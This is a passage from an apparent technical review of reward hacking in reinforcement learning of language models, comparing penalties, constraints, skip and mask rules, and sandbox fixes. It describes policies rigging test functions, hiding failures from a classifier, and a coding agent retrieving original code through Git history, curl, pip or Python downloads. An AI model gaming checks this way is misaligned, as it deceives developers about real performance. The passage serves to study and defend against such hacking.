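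Dai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between familiar answers, but on only 58.1% when answers contained tokens that the proxy's training data didn't support. Such answers became more common during training. When the researchers assigned the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens, the gold reward kept rising and finished higher than under the other methods. Their rule sets a threshold on how familiar the text is, and crossing it brings a penalty instead of a skipped update.

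Capping the reward itself has a different weakness. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests a method that steers a model's output without retraining it, and reports that a simple cap reduced hacking but removed the differences between good answers. If the cap is 5, answers scored 6 and 9 both receive 5, so the method no longer favours the better one. Performance was sometimes worse than with the uncapped reward.

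*RePO* (2025) is closer to skipping because it uses a threshold to filter the preference data that a model learns from. It compares six thresholds on Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B and finds that moderate filtering improves the models while heavy filtering makes them worse. The filter isn't designed to detect hacks, but the result is another example of harm from dropping too much data.

Developers can update the estimate instead of limiting how far they optimise it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that over-optimisation shrinks when developers repeatedly retrain the reward model and the policy. The improvement begins to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remains.

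### How constrained optimisation responds to a violation

Skipping leaves a violation out of the update, whereas constrained optimisation uses it to push the policy back towards the limit. A well-known example is Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states its objective as

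$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where r is the reward, c is the cost and τ is the limit. The constraint applies to the average cost, so it allows some harmful answers as long as the average stays low enough.

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit as a self-adjusting penalty. On the coding task, suppose each flagged hack counts as 1 and the limit is 5% of answers. If 25% of answers are hacks, a multiplier that starts at 0 and has a step size of 1 rises by 0.20 per update. After 15 updates at that rate it reaches 3.0, the size of the fixed penalty in *Steering RL Training*, and it keeps rising until hacks fall to 5%.

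The multiplier also compensates for random misses. If the classifier misses one hack in ten, the penalty rises enough to make up for them. False positives are a bigger problem. If the classifier flags 10% of innocent answers, the policy can't reach a 5% limit just by giving up hacking, and the penalty on those answers keeps growing. If the classifier consistently misses one kind of hack, the multiplier shrinks to zero once the policy has switched to that kind, because the share of answers flagged falls below the limit.

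*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the multiplier method because its guarantees apply only to an average over many versions of the policy, and averaging the parameters of a large model isn't practical. It uses a fixed weight λ and turns the correction on only when the limit is exceeded:

$$\nabla L = -\nabla J_R + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{J_C > 0\}\,\nabla J_C$$

Training minimises L, where J_R is the expected reward and J_C is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. The update is based only on the reward unless the expected cost is above the limit, in which case it is also chosen to reduce the cost. A trainer could instead ignore the reward until the cost is back under the limit.

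In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a constraint, a fixed penalty and a filter on models that had already learned to hack. They reconstructed a model's implicit reward from its behaviour, split it into features, and identified the features that were unusually active in known hacks. They used the total contribution of these features as a hacking score. The next table shows their results in a simulated over-optimisation test, where a smaller gap between proxy and gold rewards means less hacking.

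| Method | Gold reward | Gap between proxy and gold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| Clipping the reward | 3.72 | 1.48 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | 4.12 | 0.71 |
| Limit on the hacking score, with a multiplier | 4.35 | 0.45 |
| Fixed penalty on the hacking score | 4.38 | 0.41 |

For the filter, the researchers drew several answers per prompt, chose the best one after penalising each for its hacking score, and discarded it if its score was above a threshold. This helped considerably, but less than the constraint or the penalty. The filtered model learned by imitation while the other two used reinforcement learning, so the comparison mixes the effect of filtering with that of the training method. All three methods needed about 100 to 500 examples of known hacks.

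A constraint can guarantee more when the cost measures exactly how much the proxy overstates true performance. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a game in which a robot should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin but can also hide them under rugs. A sensor rewards the robot whenever dirt disappears from view. The cost counts each piece that the robot hides or is still carrying at the end, so the sensor's total always equals the dirt delivered plus the cost. Capping the cost at K would therefore guarantee that the robot delivers at least the sensor's total minus K.

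Osei proved this for a hard cap but trained the robot with a fixed penalty. The robot stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, compared with none under the sensor reward alone. It also needed examples of honest cleaning, and when new experience overwrote them in an earlier version, its performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. The same accounting applies to the coding task, where the number of answers that pass `run_tests()` equals the number of correct answers plus the number of hacks. A cap on hacks would guarantee a minimum number of correct answers for any given number of passes, but only if the classifier counted every hack.

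## Skip rules in large training runs

Developers also skip updates on samples for reasons unrelated to reward hacking, such as when an answer exceeds a length limit or a model fails to use its tools during an episode. Researchers have tested these rules mostly on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion in the test-overwriting experiments. A program can check both conditions perfectly, so the results show how skipping affects a policy when the classifier makes no errors.

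### Answers that hit the length limit

An answer that reaches the length limit has no final result, so the scoring program marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. *DAPO* masked the loss of such answers when training Qwen2.5-32B and gained six points on AIME 2024. The mask was the first technique added, so this gain compares training with and without it. The length penalty came later, after another change to the training method. In the final recipe, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1.

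Masking also removes the punishment for exceeding the length limit, so answers could keep growing until many never finish. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a controlled test of this on a model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At the start of a similar run, roughly 40% of answers hit the limit. The test compared giving such answers zero reward with two forms of masking, which correspond to the full and kept averages in the earlier derivation.

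A correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, so overall accuracy is ρK, where ρ is the share of answers that finish and K is the accuracy of finished answers. The next table shows the direct push towards finishing, calculated from the derivation.

| Treatment of answers that hit the limit | Direct push towards finishing | Push when 40% hit the limit | Share hitting the limit during training |
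|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | K | K | Falls |
| Mask, full average as baseline | (1 − ρ)K | 0.4K | Between the other two |
| Mask, kept average as baseline | 0 | 0 | Rises steadily |

The measured rates follow the predicted order. Using the full average here discourages unfinished answers because they score below it, but encourages hacks because successful ones score above it.

With the kept average, the accuracy of finished answers rose while overall accuracy fell. The Skywork researchers call this a form of reward hacking. The policy got no direct push to finish, which explains why it didn't learn to finish more often, but not why it finished less often. A plausible cause is the incentive to hide failures, which the derivation predicted for hacks. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, six wrong ones and six that hit the limit. K is 0.40, so a wrong answer has an advantage of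 −0.40 and an unfinished one has zero. If three of the wrong answers ran over the limit instead, K would rise to 0.57, although still only four of the 16 answers would be correct.

The researchers didn't test this explanation. The policy may also have written longer reasoning because doing so made its finished answers more accurate, even though it finished fewer of them. In either case, a policy can raise K by having more of its answers dropped, even if the rule for dropping them makes no mistakes.

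Zero reward also had a drawback. In the first 100 steps of a run without masking, the policy mostly learned to finish sooner, and the accuracy of its finished answers fell sharply before it began to recover. But when the researchers later raised the limit to 32,000 tokens for testing, all three treatments gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024. The model trained without masking used fewer tokens, so they left masking out of their final recipe.

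### When masking beats a penalty

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares masking with a negative reward for overlong answers at four successive length limits, with both runs in each comparison starting from the same model. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers initially exceeded the limit. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and had almost disappeared by 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, the negative reward worked better.

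| Test after training at the 32,000-token limit | Masking | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The differences on AIME are small. The researchers report a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score, so random variation in the sampled answers could easily produce a gap of 1.2 points. The negative reward also led to shorter answers, and its advantage remained when both models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

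The change with the limit makes sense if a short limit cuts off a lot of good reasoning. A penalty then discourages work that only needed more space, much as a penalty based on a poor hack classifier discourages legitimate code. A generous limit cuts off fewer good answers, so a penalty does less harm. This suggests skipping is most useful when many flagged samples are good, and a penalty is better when most of them are bad.

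The two studies' results still differ at the shortest limit, 8,000 tokens, where the Skywork researchers found no benefit from masking. They started from a different model, which may explain the difference.

### Length and repetition without punishment

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, varies the share of eligible answers that the trainer masks. With more masking, answers lengthened faster and settled closer to the length limit, though masking 30% of eligible answers lengthened them about as fast as masking all of them. Performance also reached its first peak sooner with more masking, but the peak was lower and the answers became less diverse. The rule did not mask answers whose last 128 tokens repeated the 128 before them, so the growth wasn't simply a result of masking obvious repetition.

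Masking had weaker or mixed effects in other experiments. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tests it as one of several ways to encourage longer reasoning and finds a relatively limited effect on length. Across the methods, fewer answers finished as length increased.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which trains versions of Qwen3-8B, masking unfinished answers led to longer answers than ordinary training when the length limit was 20,000 tokens, but shorter ones when it was 8,000. A masked answer can't directly teach the policy to be brief. But if the correct answers that finish tend to be shorter than the wrong ones, reinforcing them would shorten the policy's answers.

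The same study measured what share of the answers that hit the limit repeated themselves endlessly. This share grew without masking, but fell and stayed low with it. The researchers think masking helps the model distinguish between finishing an answer and running out of space. However, the measure covers only answers that hit the limit, so the share can also fall if masking adds more long but coherent answers to that group, even if the policy doesn't write fewer repetitive ones.

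*PAEC* (2026) describes training with a limit of only 3,072 tokens, in which an unfinished answer can't reliably earn a positive reward. About a tenth of answers initially reached the limit, and the policy then learned to write fewer that did. There was no masked run for comparison, so this only illustrates how a policy can adapt when answers that exceed the limit lose the reward.

These studies show that masking can remove the pressure to finish. The remaining rewards then determine whether answers become longer or shorter, so unpunished answers don't always grow.

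### Episodes with empty tool turns

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, trained models to solve mathematics problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading its output. They noticed that failing episodes often contained a void turn, in which the model wrote neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, for example because it stopped halfway through a program or repeated itself. Their rule drops any episode that contains a void turn.

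Void turns often follow a chain of errors. The output of a program can look unlike the text the model learned from, and the model's next turn then contains tokens to which it gives very low probabilities. Later turns build on this text, so the problem gets worse. Such tokens can cause extremely large updates. The size of a token's gradient, measured at the scores that the model converts into probabilities, includes the factor

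$$\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where P(c) is the probability of the token the model wrote and the sum covers every possible token. If the model writes a token with a probability of 0.95 and the others are all very unlikely, the factor is about 0.05. If it writes a token with a probability of 0.001 while another has 0.95, the factor is about 1.38, or nearly 28 times as large.

The gradient also scales with the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping doesn't limit a rise in this ratio when the advantage is negative. In these runs, the trainer split each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 128, so the policy changed between updates on the same batch. If a token's probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 between those updates, the ratio alone would make its gradient 10 times larger.

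A void turn also makes it harder to learn from the rest of the episode. The episode usually fails, and its negative advantage applies to both the sensible early turns and the broken later ones. Xue and colleagues argue that this penalises sound multi-turn work and pushes the policy towards using a single turn, which is safer.

The paper compares its rule with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives each method's best score within 1,000 gradient steps, because the alternatives were unstable.

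| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Filter by low token probability | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Filter by high probability ratio | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the episode in the update | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Drop episodes with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Dropping the episodes also kept the gradients much more stable. The two filters based on token probabilities target the apparent cause of the large gradients more directly, but they didn't fix the instability. Stopping at a void turn prevents more broken text, but the failed episode still enters the update. This is the closest comparison with a penalty, and dropping the episode raised the AIME score by a further 24 points.

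The gain probably wouldn't carry over to reward hacking. Skipping helps here because episodes with void turns produce destructive updates and penalize good work. A rigged test function can be ordinary, fluent code, so there is no reason to expect it to cause the same instability. The higher score also doesn't mean that the model unlearned void turns. An appendix shows SimpleTIR-7B producing a void turn followed by corrupted text on an AIME problem, although one example can't show how often this happens.

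### The incentive to evade the rule

Training gives the policy little incentive to hide an unfinished answer or a void turn. The policy can't hide that an answer exceeds a token count. It could avoid a void turn by adding a trivial program such as `print(1)`, but if the episode still failed, it would receive a negative advantage instead of zero.

The policy has the opposite incentive with hacks, because a hack that the classifier misses earns more than the average kept answer. We therefore can't tell from the length and tool rules whether a policy would learn to fool a hack classifier. The Skywork result is still relevant, because the share of dropped answers rose even though the rule made no mistakes.

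### What developers do with flagged hacks

Xiaomi gives zero reward to confirmed hacks in its training runs, while IQuest-Q1's developers exclude them from training. Neither description compares the two treatments on the same model, so the small-model experiments remain the better guide to how their effects differ.

Long agent episodes complicate both choices. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, trained a coding agent through the same software that would run it after training. That software may summarise the conversation or start helper agents, so one attempt at a task can become several training samples. Attempts produced 2.4 samples on average, and only 36% produced a single sample. Every sample receives the reward for the whole attempt. If a classifier flags only the sample in which the agent looks up the answer, the agent is still fully rewarded for using that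 answer in the other samples, so a skip rule would have to drop the whole attempt.

Splitting an attempt into several samples also complicates the choice of baseline. In an example from He and colleagues, a successful attempt with a reward of 1 becomes three samples, and a failed attempt with a reward of 0 stays as one. The average reward is 0.5 if the trainer counts attempts and 0.75 if it counts samples. They prefer to count attempts, so that the way the software happens to split them doesn't change the baseline.

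Another option is to skip only the bad parts of an episode. The AllSpark Team's *ROSS* (2026) does this after reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a model on its own earlier successes. A language-model judge rejects successful answers that contain no reasoning worth imitating, then selects the useful passages in the others. The unselected passages stay in the model's context, but it isn't trained to imitate them. In one controlled test, the average score on six benchmarks was 58.4 before fine-tuning and 57.7 after fine-tuning on every successful answer. Skipping the rejected answers raised it to 58.5, and skipping the unselected passages as well raised it to 62.2.

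Most of the gain therefore came from choosing passages within answers. This is encouraging for hacks that contain some good code, but the method would be risky in reinforcement learning. If a trainer masked only the rigged test function and kept the reward of 3.5, the update would reinforce the wrong solution that had passed the rigged test, so the trainer would also need to correct the reward.

### Closing the loophole

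He and colleagues removed the opportunity to hack instead of filtering the hacked episodes. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 6,000 tasks from SWE-smith, a collection made by inserting bugs into real Python projects. The original working code still existed in each project's history and often online. They used AI agents to search the training logs for problems, and found that the coding agent had learned to obtain the original code in four ways:

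- searching the Git history for the correct version
- downloading source code from GitHub with `wget` or `curl`
- downloading the package with `pip`
- downloading the code with Python's networking libraries

The researchers disabled Git commands, hid the folder containing the project's history, and blocked network access except to approved services. The network block stops three of the four hacks because it doesn't depend on which command the agent uses. A classifier that recognised only `curl` and `pip` could miss a download through Python, giving the policy a way to keep hacking.

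Closing a loophole also avoids the main drawbacks of skipping. An agent that tries to download the answer gets an error and can still attempt the task honestly, so the trainer doesn't lose the episode. If the agent fails, its reward reflects the failure, and the trainer doesn't need to identify the attempted hack. But the agent gets no practice with Git or online resources, which a programmer would normally use. The fix also blocks only the routes the researchers found and any others that depend on the same access.

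The trained agent solved 56.4% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 41.8% before training. The researchers compared different ways of averaging rewards and losses, but they didn't do a run with the loopholes open or with skipping in place of the repairs, so the improvement isn't evidence of how much the safeguards helped.

The same approach would suit the LeetCode task, where the trainer could run the real tests in a place the model can't modify. It is less suited to the biography task, where the policy earned points for invented details. That hack doesn't depend on access to a file or network connection, so the trainer would have to improve the reward itself, which requires telling true details from false ones.
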